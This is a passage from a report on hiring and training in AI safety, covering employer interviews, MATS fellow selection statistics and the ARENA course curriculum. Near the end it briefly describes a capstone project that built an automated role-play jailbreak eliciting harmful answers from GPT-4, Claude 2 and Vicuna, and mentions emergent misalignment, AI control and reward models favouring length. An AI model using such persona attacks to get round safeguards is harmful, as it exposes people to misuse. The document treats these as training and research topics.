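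This fits what Teichman's interviewees told him about hiring. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, followed by a strong recommendation from someone whose judgement they knew. Both counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Hiring this way favours people who already know someone in the field. An engineer who has spent ten years at a bank may need very little supervision, but the bank's managers are unlikely to know anyone at a safety organisation. A fellowship mentor can supply the missing reference after watching the engineer work for several months.

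Employers disagreed about how long that should take. Some thought three-month projects were often too short to distinguish people who could work independently from people who did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Teichman also suggests that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, so that employers who don't know a mentor well can compare fellows more easily.

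Recruitment also takes up staff time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that organisations are sorting through more and more applications, some prepared with AI, and that the applicants for a single post may together spend thousands of hours applying. Its suggestions include joint recruitment and shared lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment. These might save senior staff some time, but newly hired juniors would still need supervision.

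Some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on the number of posts prevented them from hiring.

Teichman's interviews suggest that the field has plenty of junior engineers but too few who can do research without much help. Jones thought in 2021 a few months' study would be enough for engineers with the right background, but independent research judgement probably takes longer to develop.

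### Research and production at frontier labs

Teichman found that frontier labs treat safety research and production work as separate jobs. Researchers explore and test ideas for making models safer. Other staff then build the successful ideas into the models that customers use. A change that reduces harmful answers in those models must not make them worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

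For example, researchers might find that some extra training stops a model from helping people make poisons. When an engineer adds that training to a commercial model, the model may start refusing to answer a pharmacist's questions about overdoses. The engineer has to find such failures, adjust the training, and check that the adjustment has not damaged anything else. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind needed more people for this kind of work.

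People outside the labs can't study production work, and it requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The labs therefore fill production jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. Even fellows who are good researchers have a hard time getting these jobs. They have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the lab's safety mission.

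An experienced software engineer may find it easier to join a lab in an ordinary engineering job and move to safety later than to enter through a fellowship. Teichman gives no figures on how often people make this move. This route also carries the risk discussed earlier, since the engineer would spend the first months or years helping the lab build and sell its models.

### The skills that employers found lacking

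Teichman's interviewees still thought people needed more technical training in machine learning, of the kind bootcamps offer. They also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, quickly understand the infrastructure it runs on, and coordinate with other teams. Another gap was in judging how carefully to write a given piece of code. A script meant for one afternoon's use can be rough, but a shared evaluation tool needs more care because colleagues may have to maintain it for years.

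Fellows who write a small program from scratch for their own project get little practice at most of this. Teichman suggests giving them access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would contribute through pull requests and have to coordinate with others. Jones's pull-request test was meant to identify much the same skills.

He thinks the most important gap may be in research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a manageable size and decide what to do first without constant guidance. Taste matters more when supervisors are scarce, because someone who has it can notice early, without a supervisor's help, that an experiment will not answer the question.

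Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had read a lot about developing research taste and found no solid method. His best advice was to form many hypotheses, test them, and work out why each succeeded or failed. Partway through the programme, MATS requires its fellows to write a research plan that explains which danger their work addresses and how it would help. However, how much guidance they get on forming hypotheses varies between mentors.

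Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. In 2025 they were still mainly hiring Iterators.

### How far to trust the interviews

MATS chose which organisations to interview based on its own understanding of the field. It probably knows employers that hire its fellows better than those that recruit ordinary software engineers, so the interviews may make fellowships and personal references seem more important than they are. The 31 people interviewed in 2024 included social scientists, funders and policy experts, so not all of them were describing their own vacancies.

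Neither report gives the number of interviewees who made each point. Teichman describes his as a synthesis of impressions, and readers can't tell whether five or 20 of the 23 interviewees mentioned supervision. The reports also don't include how many posts stayed empty or how long employers took to hire. Anonymity may have encouraged the 2024 interviewees to speak frankly, but it also prevents others from checking what they said. yams and colleagues presented their findings as a "distilled consensus", which makes it harder to see where the interviewees disagreed.

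A reader of the second report asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. Someone replying for MATS said it had not expressly checked. Their impression was that the three types were still useful and that the earlier findings had been right about the general direction, although labs now wanted Iterators with much better research taste. A proper check would compare the 2024 table with the people those organisations later hired. The interviewees in 2024 had made conflicting predictions about what the field would need.

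MATS also benefits from some of its findings. Its September 2026 job advert, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, gives its mission as solving "the talent bottleneck", and both reports end by asking for donations. A finding that employers rely on fellowships to identify good people helps MATS raise money. The finding that supervisors are scarce is less useful to MATS, because training more juniors would not relieve the shortage for several years. That makes it more believable than a finding that the field just needed more fellows.

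Kidd has repeated much of the account in interviews, but these add little independent evidence. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he says Iterators have historically been most in demand and explains why this is starting to change. The host acknowledges that he has donated to MATS and that MATS sponsors the podcast.

#### What job adverts show

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses AI safety and security jobs posted on the 80,000 Hours job board in the three years to March 2026. The board tagged 43% of them as needing research skills and 20.7% as needing software engineering. The software engineering share was 39.2% at AI labs and 33% at the UK's AISI, but only 11.7% at other public institutions.

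Almost half of the software engineering posts also had a research tag, which fits MATS's finding that employers want engineers who can do research. At the labs, 111 of 253 did (44%). The other 142 may include some of the production work that Teichman describes, but many software posts at labs were in information security.

These figures count advertised jobs, some of which may be easy to fill. They also leave out jobs that organisations fill privately. If employers rely on trusted colleagues as much as Teichman found, those could include a large share of senior jobs, which he says are the hardest to fill.

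### Is the shortage of engineers or of founders?

In April 2026 a newcomer to the field reviewed everything she could find from the previous three years on hiring in AI safety, and reached a conclusion close to Teichman's. She found that the field had strong programmes for junior technical researchers but lacked senior people to mentor them, particularly research managers. Security was the only engineering specialism she singled out. She also found shortages of experienced operations staff, people who understand both technology and policy, and grantmakers. She cited an estimate that the whole field had only 30 to 60 grantmakers.

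She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the roughly 600 technical staff counted in September 2025. Her estimate comes from unpublished research, and some people may complete more than one fellowship, but even half as many would outnumber the existing staff. The field probably could not supervise them all.

The review relies heavily on MATS and Kidd, as its author acknowledges, and Kidd gave her feedback on it, so it does not independently confirm MATS's findings. She found only anecdotal evidence on whether the field has too few founders.

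Kidd thinks it does. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that researchers get more status, more pay and better access to advisers than people who start organisations, so potential founders become researchers instead. He also thinks the cautious, sceptical people who worry most about AI seldom start companies, and that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. A good founder can create jobs and training for many people, so losing one harms the field more than losing one researcher.

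According to Kidd, the number of people working in safety research is growing by 25% a year, while applications to MATS are growing much faster. At that rate the field would be about six times its present size in eight years. Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times larger, and growing even tenfold in those eight years would require about 33% a year. He calls training programmes and founders the main constraints, though he told Into AI Safety that the main one was mentorship. Both can be true if new organisations and programmes produce new mentors, but a founder who hires ten juniors also needs someone to supervise them.

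Kidd admits that he has less evidence for his argument than he would like, and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder himself. One critic replied that anyone who only wanted to grow the field could send people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take on a great many. The critic thought this would often do harm, but took it as evidence that the field could grow without new founders. Teichman's interviews only partly support this, because some large organisations had room for more staff but had not approved the posts.

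The critic also doubted that fast growth was desirable, because as a field attracts more money and prestige, more applicants learn to say what selectors want to hear and become harder to judge. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme and felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them.

They also disagreed about what new founders would do. The critic expected many of them to sell training environments to the big labs, which might make AI more dangerous, and wanted founders to show first that they understood the field's problems, for instance by publishing their ideas. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. The critic pointed out that selling environments had only recently become very profitable and expected many more such companies within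 a year or two. Another reader thought Kidd was overestimating how much one founder can multiply other people's work, because it is hard to keep recruits on the most important problems when easier ones are available.

Engineers could still be scarce even if Kidd's argument is right. The small organisations in the 2024 interviews wanted Iterators first and machine-learning engineers second. If more people started organisations like these, the new organisations would probably compete for the same engineers who can already work with little supervision.

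## How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

A fellowship gives newcomers supervision that many employers cannot spare, so it has to choose who receives it. In early 2026 MATS chose from more than 2,200 people, and detailed figures exist on how it weighed their engineering against their research.

### What MATS offers

The MATS *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest cohort so far. Besides the $1,250 a week, MATS offered each fellow housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing. Some mentors let their fellows work remotely.

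Most fellows do one research project, which they work out with their mentor in the first weeks. MATS also gives each fellow a research manager, who checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects and comments on plans. This reduces how much supervision the mentors have to do.

At the end of the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their summer work without knowing whose it is. About 75% continue. Extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

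MATS tells applicants that machine learning experience is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security. It wants people who can direct their own research, and discourages applications from those who mainly want coursework or a credential.

### Where the figures come from

The figures on selection come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned working analysis dated 10 May 2026. It contains 31 short studies of the summer 2026 applications and of earlier cohorts. The writer calls MATS "we" and had access to its application records and mentors' ratings, so the analysis probably came from inside the organisation.

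A language model apparently did some of the work, since the notes to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cite a CLAUDE.md file, where programmers keep instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. This may be why some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, which are safer to rely on. In *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, for example, the text describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. In a MATS alumni survey, the text ranks connections and stronger CVs above new skills as the main benefits of the fellowship, but skills come first in the table, with 32 mentions.

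MATS's public announcements describe a selection process in several stages, but they don't give the scoring formula or the number of people who passed each stage, so both still need confirmation from MATS. The figures MATS has published are consistent with the analysis. MATS planned for 120 fellows, and the analysis counts 126 offers. MATS also said that about 7% of the people who completed every stage of the application got a place in summer 2025. According to the analysis, 1,454 people completed applications for that cohort and mentors later rated 106 fellows, which is 7.3%.

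### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Until summer 2025, each mentor or team chose from its own applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how one applicant answered written questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. The applicant accepted an offer from a different mentor, whose questions they had not had time to answer.

MATS began to centralise its reviews with the next cohort and fully centralised them for summer 2026. In stage 1, applicants spent an hour or two on a form about their background and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. In stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applications against a rubric, and MATS advanced the people with the highest scores. In stage 3, applicants chose particular streams, each the project area of one mentor or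 team. The mentors or teams set work tests or held interviews, then ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top and put the others on a waiting list.

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | People | Fall from previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 212 | 90.4% |
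| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 1,187 | 36.5% |
| Had a test, an interview or other serious attention from a stream | 519 | 285 | 23.6% |
| Won a place in at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 330 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 63 | 5.7% |

Stage 1 removed few people. Grading with the rubric then removed 1,187, about 60% of those graded. At stage 3, the streams ranked 189 of the remaining 804 people, or 23.5%, although the accompanying text gives the figure as about 30%.

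Most applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on models, and 107 of its 1,683 applicants (6.4%) received offers. The compute infrastructure track, which might seem the best fit for a software engineer, had the lowest offer rate of the five tracks, with six of its 277 applicants (2.2%) receiving offers. Since people could choose several tracks, some of those six may have been offered places in streams outside that track.

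The 5.7% is within the 3–10% range quoted earlier for selective full-time programmes. MATS has said that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% of those who began an application for summer 2025. The rise from 4.3% to 5.7% may not mean that MATS has become easier to enter, because it shortened the application between the two rounds and the 126 are offers, some of which people may have declined.

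### How the formula scores an engineer

For the empirical track, the rubric produced a score between 0 and 4:

Score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skill = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Software engineering makes up 30% of a component worth 35% of the score, so it counts for 10.5% of the total. Machine-learning engineering counts for 17.5% and mathematics for 7%.

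The formula also adjusts the research score for relevance. Research close to what the chosen streams do keeps its full score, while MATS multiplies the score by 0.85 for adjacent work and by 0.60 for distant work. A physicist's papers may therefore count only 60% as much as equally good papers on language models.

*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* describes how the language model grades a CV by sorting each skill into one of three levels. "Familiar" means the applicant has come across the skill but gives no evidence of using it. "Applied" requires evidence from a project or job, and "Expert" requires deep experience, such as publications or leadership. This could disadvantage some engineers, because a lot of good commercial code is private and has no accompanying paper.

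Two hypothetical applicants have the same machine-learning engineering, mathematics and soft skills. One is an excellent software engineer who has done a little research in an adjacent area, while the other is an excellent researcher in a directly relevant area whose coding ability is modest.

| | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 | 4 × 1.00 = 4.00 |
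| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Technical skill | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | **1.785** | **3.045** |

The analysis doesn't state a passing score, but *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives an average of 2.46 for empirical applicants at stage 3 and 1.78 for those MATS rejected at stage 2. So the researcher very probably advances, and the engineer probably doesn't.

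This engineer already has full marks for software engineering and can't gain more from it. One more point for research would add 0.425 even after the adjustment, slightly more than the 0.42 added by going from the lowest software engineering mark to the highest. With two more points for research, the engineer would reach 2.635 and have a good chance of advancing.

#### Ways round the score

MATS advanced 14 applicants who had missed the bar but scored in the top 10% on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone in the empirical track at stage 3. With only 14 people, the true rate for such applicants could be anywhere from 16% to 61%, so they may have been no more attractive to streams than average.

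The writer concludes that this route clearly added value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. That is a weak comparison, since those 14 averaged only 0.06 out of 4. The strong coders averaged 2.55, which is above the stage 3 average and surprising for people who had supposedly missed the bar. They were much better all-round applicants than the invented engineer.

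Another 133 people advanced because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Streams ranked 22 of them (17%).

### What predicted a place in the rankings

The analysis uses AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score predicts selection. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every ranked person outscored every unranked one.

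Suppose streams rank two applicants, who scored 3.1 and 2.4, and pass over three, who scored 2.8, 2.0 and 1.5. Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives six pairs. The ranked applicant scored higher in all but one of them (2.4 against 2.8), so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

Across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, MATS's score predicted which applicants the streams ranked with an AUC of 0.82. That figure is partly circular, because applicants with low scores usually didn't reach the streams. Among those who reached stage 3, the score still predicted the streams' choices, but the AUC fell to 0.68. If we compare each ranked applicant with each unranked one at that stage, the ranked applicant had the lower score in about a third of the pairs.

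MATS chose the weights in the formula by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* works out which weights would best have predicted the streams' choices among 480 people at stage 3:

| Skill | Weight in MATS's formula | Weight that best fits the streams' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
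| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

Research dominates in both columns, and software engineering has a slightly larger weight in the fitted weights than in MATS's own. The zero for machine-learning engineering is surprising, given how often employers ask for it. But the fitted weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, which could be chance, and the calculation is based on 65 ranked applicants.

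The writer also recommends rejecting everyone in the bottom 30–40% of scores at stage 3, saying that streams almost never rank them. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of people in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. If MATS had rejected the bottom 30%, it would have lost 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table, about a quarter.

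#### Research taste, references and views on risk

About half the empirical applicants at stage 3 took a test of research taste, in which they assessed an imaginary research project. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The results barely correlated with MATS's overall score, so the test probably measured something that the CVs did not. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test. On average, they scored as well as the people with the top grade, but streams ranked only three of them.

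*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not. By contrast, they ranked 4.4% of applicants who had a reference from an industry other than AI and 9.2% of those who did not. People with safety references probably had other advantages, so the reference itself may account for only part of the gap. Still, the gap matches what hiring managers told MATS in 2025.

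MATS also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and compared their answers with its own. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* finds that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with MATS, and 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. People who take the risks seriously may well make better fellows, but applicants could also learn which order MATS prefers, which is the kind of gaming that worried Kidd's critic. The number of safety courses and programmes an applicant had been involved in barely predicted whether streams ranked them.

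### Which streams wanted software engineers

A single formula hides large differences between streams. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups them into families and estimates how much each skill improved an applicant's chances in each family, holding the other skills constant:

| Stream family | Research | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
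| Interpretability | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

A higher number means that the skill made more difference. In the control and oversight streams, which study how to supervise models that people can't fully trust, software engineering had the highest number, just ahead of soft skills. For an applicant with a 9% chance of a place in one of those rankings, raising their software engineering score by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) would raise that chance to about 14%.

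In interpretability, the same improvement would take someone from 7% to less than 8%, while an equal improvement in mathematics would take them to about 19%. This makes sense, because interpretability researchers spend much of their time analysing the large arrays of numbers inside a model. Control researchers need realistic settings in which a model can act and someone can monitor it, and building those is closer to ordinary software work.

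Software engineering counted for little in selection for the dangerous-capability evaluation streams. The reason is less obvious here, since these evaluations need sealed-off environments and reliable scorers. Perhaps nearly all applicants to those streams could already code well enough, or perhaps the streams relied on their own work tests instead of CVs.

These estimates are rough because each is based on about 330 people and the streams in a family ranked at most 60 of their applicants. The table has no margins of error. The writer describes mathematics as "strongly negative" for control and oversight, although its figure in the table is slightly positive. The security streams ranked too few people for any estimate.

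Individual streams' rankings agreed only loosely with MATS's overall score. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports that the correlation between the score and a stream's own ranking was typically about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was above 0.5 for some streams and negative for others. An engineer who reaches stage 3 can therefore gain a lot by choosing streams carefully.

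### The coding test that did not predict mentors' ratings

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took the same test from CodeSignal, a company that sells coding assessments to employers. Anthropic used one too, and the applicant who described the sixth cohort simply submitted their Anthropic result to MATS. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with MATS's admission decisions, and then with the ratings that mentors gave the fellows:

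| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did well on the test were much more likely to become fellows, but mentors rated those fellows no higher than fellows who had done worse on it. The writer calls this finding robust and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

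The admission figures are partly circular, because MATS used the test to help choose fellows. Each correlation with mentors' ratings could easily be wrong by 0.25 in either direction, but the three cohorts average roughly −0.1, so a strong positive link among the fellows is unlikely.

Coding skill may still be useful to fellows. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and admission changes the correlation between coding skill and ratings.

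#### How selection hides a useful skill

Imagine nine applicants, one for each combination of a coding score of 1, 2 or 3 and a research score of 1, 2 or 3. Each person's performance as a fellow is the sum of their two scores, so coding matters exactly as much as research. Among all nine, the correlation between coding and performance is 0.71.

If the programme admits only people whose scores add up to 5 or more, three get in: one with 2 for coding and 3 for research, one with 3 and 2, and one with 3 for both. Among these three, the correlation between coding and performance is only 0.50, although coding is as useful as before.

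This is partly because the weakest coders were not admitted, which leaves less variation in coding scores, and partly because the only admitted person with a lower coding score has top marks for research. Applicants who are weaker at either coding or research have to be stronger at the other to get in, and that strength makes up for the weakness.

The effect can be larger. Suppose the programme admits the same three people, but research actually matters more than coding to how well a fellow performs:

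| How much research matters | Correlation of coding with performance, all nine applicants | The same correlation, three admitted |
|---|---|---|
| As much as coding | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Twice as much | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Three times as much | 0.32 | −0.19 |

In every row, an extra point of coding adds a full point to performance. Yet in the bottom two rows the correlations among admitted people are 0.00 and −0.19, close to the range MATS found. If coding added nothing to performance, the correlation among the three would be −0.50.

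The example shows that the correlation could be near zero even if coding helps MATS fellows. It does not prove that coding helps them, and real admissions are messier. The writer's advice could still be right. In the bottom two rows, the programme gives coding and research equal weight when it should give research more. If MATS was making a similar mistake, it should have relied less on the coding test, even if coding was useful.

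The same effect might explain why machine-learning engineering got no weight in the fitted formula. Some applicants may have reached stage 3 because they were strong in machine-learning engineering, and the streams may then have rejected them because their research was weak.

#### Better tests of the same question

The cleanest test of the coding scores would be to admit some people regardless of their scores and see how they do. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a programme that nearly did this by accident. For two years, the organisers found no evidence that interview scores predicted how engaged the people they admitted would become. Then one autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed, which would let them check the scores across the full range of interviewees.

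MATS could do something similar, on a smaller scale, with the 14 strong coders it let through for summer 2026. The analysis dates from before that cohort began, so it has no ratings for them. Streams ranked only five of the 14, so the results could only be suggestive.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one MATS stream, which set applicants a five-hour take-home task in research engineering. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers the 87 people who completed it. Their marks on the task had a correlation of about 0.15 with both their software engineering scores and their coding-test results, and 0.05 with MATS's overall score. The true correlation could be zero in all three cases. The writer rightly warns here that the 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and that the correlations would probably be higher among applicants in general. The same warning applies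 to the coding test and mentors' ratings.

#### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors scored fellows on their skill in the subject, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to the mission, but not specifically on coding. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate them highly on everything, so the ratings may miss someone whose careful engineering prevented a wrong result.

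Other information from the applications did not predict the ratings very well either. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, CVs and, where available, reviewers' marks, which together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, although the paper's text says less than 25% in all of them. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same 55 to 67 people it had fitted them to. How well a fellow does may depend a lot on the project and on how well they get on with their mentor. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, an applicant's publication record predicts both ratings and later papers more consistently than any other information MATS collects.

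A language model's grades for CVs may also predict mentors' ratings less well than human reviewers' marks do. In two earlier cohorts, counts of the skills that a model had labelled Familiar, Applied or Expert accounted for about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while marks from MATS's reviewers accounted for 16–18%. MATS's full formula uses much more than these counts and might do better, but nobody had tested it on those cohorts.

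### Later cohorts

MATS continued to test applicants for autumn 2026. It says that stage 2 uses "standardized assessments" of the skills that best predict success in certain tracks. Applicants who pass then rank the streams they want to join.

The autumn programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS pays autumn fellows $5,000 a month and gives them $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, it is offering up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks, compared with about $4,000 in summer 2026. A bigger computing budget lets fellows run larger experiments, which are harder to engineer.

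MATS had never run an autumn cohort before, but now plans three fellowships a year. It has also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. More fellows will need more mentors, but MATS has become selective about mentors as well. It accepted every mentor applicant for summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. Many people are apparently willing to supervise newcomers, but MATS doesn't have enough mentors whose supervision it trusts.

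## ARENA, a five-week course in machine-learning engineering

MATS gives half of an applicant's technical-skill mark for machine-learning engineering, which many software engineers have never had to do at work. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches it in five weeks of full-time practice. Participants work in London at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that safety organisations share with several training programmes. ARENA pays for their travel and housing but gives them no stipend.

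### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

ARENA took much of its method from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research ran twice in 2022. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, from Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, advertised three weeks of teaching with all expenses paid. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy.

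Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes a schedule of about eight hours of pair programming a day, plus lectures and reading. Participants built small pieces of machine-learning software instead of reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones, because Shlegeris thought people learn much faster when they quickly find out whether they were right.

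Some participants were surprised by how little of the course was about alignment. Shlegeris believed that safety research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding them for any other purpose, so people could study the systems first and apply the knowledge to safety later.

Redwood hired three of the 28 people who took the first course and offered a job to a fourth, although about two-thirds of the 28 were students who could not start work straight away. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. Unlike most employers, Redwood had watched these people work for weeks, and hiring managers later told MATS that they trusted this kind of evidence most.

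Redwood Research has no plans for a third round, but other groups took up its curriculum. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*, for example, advertised a two-week version for people with no machine-learning experience. Callum McDougall founded ARENA, which ran its second round over six weeks in May and June 2023. In their account of that round, O'Rourke and McDougall credit both MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep-learning curriculum, a free sequence of papers and exercises for people who want to work on aligning language models.

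The second round included four days on training at scale, which means splitting a model's training across many processors. Participants gave this chapter a median of 5 out of 10 for its structure, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move its most important parts into other chapters. The change may have been right for the course, but Andy Jones had written that engineers mostly lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and this chapter came closest to providing it.

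### What participants build each week

ARENA 7.0 ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026. The first week, on neural networks, was optional, and 23 of the 29 participants took it. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a picture into an output such as a label. Participants write and train networks in PyTorch, and study backpropagation, which calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error.

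In MLAB's version, participants wrote every layer of an image-recognition network called ResNet and then loaded the weights of a trained copy. This tested their code well, because a mistake in any layer will usually make the network mislabel pictures it should recognise. Safety engineers seldom write such layers at work, but they need to know how the layers can fail. For example, if a model does not learn to refuse dangerous requests, the cause may be poor training examples or a bug that stops some of the weights from changing.

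#### Transformers and interpretability

In the second week, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and generate text with it. They then use the TransformerLens library to replicate findings about how transformers work internally. One exercise covers induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

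Another exercise uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to". A good model continues with "Anna". To find out which components produce this answer, a researcher can run the model on a second sentence with the names swapped, copy one component's internal values from that run into the first, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that component carries information about who should receive the ball.

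Safety engineers use the same methods to look for things that don't show in a model's answers. Participants also study linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, for instance to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. This week is probably the hardest of the five, and 15 of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0 chose it as their favourite.

#### Reinforcement learning

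In the third week, participants write agents that learn by trial and reward. They start with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. They go on to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which changes the agent's behaviour in small steps so that one lucky result does not have too much influence. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a language model.

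Companies use these methods to shape how their models behave, and the methods can go wrong in ways that matter for safety. If people comparing answers slightly prefer longer ones, a reward model trained on their choices may give high scores for length, and the language model may learn to write needlessly long answers. An engineer who has built the whole process knows to check the reward model as well as the answers. Participants in ARENA 2.0 complained that ready-made libraries hid these details, so O'Rourke and McDougall planned to have people write more of the code from scratch.

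#### Evaluations

ARENA added the week on evaluations in September 2024, when its staff knew of no high-quality teaching material on the subject. Participants choose a danger to measure, use a language model to generate test questions, and build agents that can carry out tasks. They run the tests in Inspect, the UK AISI's framework. This is the week that most resembles the evaluation described at the beginning of this report, and much of the work is ordinary software engineering.

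It is also the week whose material participants think they could most easily have learned alone. In the eighth round, some found the exercises less polished than in earlier weeks and got less feedback on whether their work was on track. They wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance.

#### The capstone project

Participants spend the last week on their own capstone project. ARENA also arranges career talks and conversations with former participants who now work in safety. In one project from ARENA 2.0, participants built an automatic attack that got models to play characters who would ignore the models' safeguards. The attack produced harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna in tests covering 43 kinds of misuse.

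Few participants seem to value the capstone most, though it gives them something to show employers. When ARENA asked the 29 participants in its seventh round what they had gained, it counted 46 answers: 14 about machine-learning skills, 12 about personal connections, 12 about confidence, six about career prospects and two about the capstone.

After that round, McDougall wrote a new chapter with five sets of exercises on alignment science. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The eighth round used this chapter and new material on AI control.

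### One exercise, step by step

A learner's page titled *ARENA* lists ray tracing as the exercise for practising Python and PyTorch, and MLAB had a similar one. Ray tracing makes a picture by following imaginary rays from a camera through each point of a screen to see what they hit. The exercise teaches people to do millions of calculations at once on large arrays of numbers, which is also how neural networks run.

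The simplest version has a flat world, one ray and one wall. Put the camera at (0, 0) and point the ray in the direction (1, 0.5). Every point on the ray is then u × (1, 0.5) for some number u. If the wall runs from (2, 0) to (2, 3), every point on it is (2, 3v), where v goes from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. The ray and the wall meet where both coordinates are equal:

u = 2 and 0.5u = 3v, so v = 1/3

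Since u is positive and v is between 0 and 1, the ray hits the wall at (2, 1). A steeper ray in the direction (1, 2) gives v = 4/3, which is beyond the end of the wall, so it misses.

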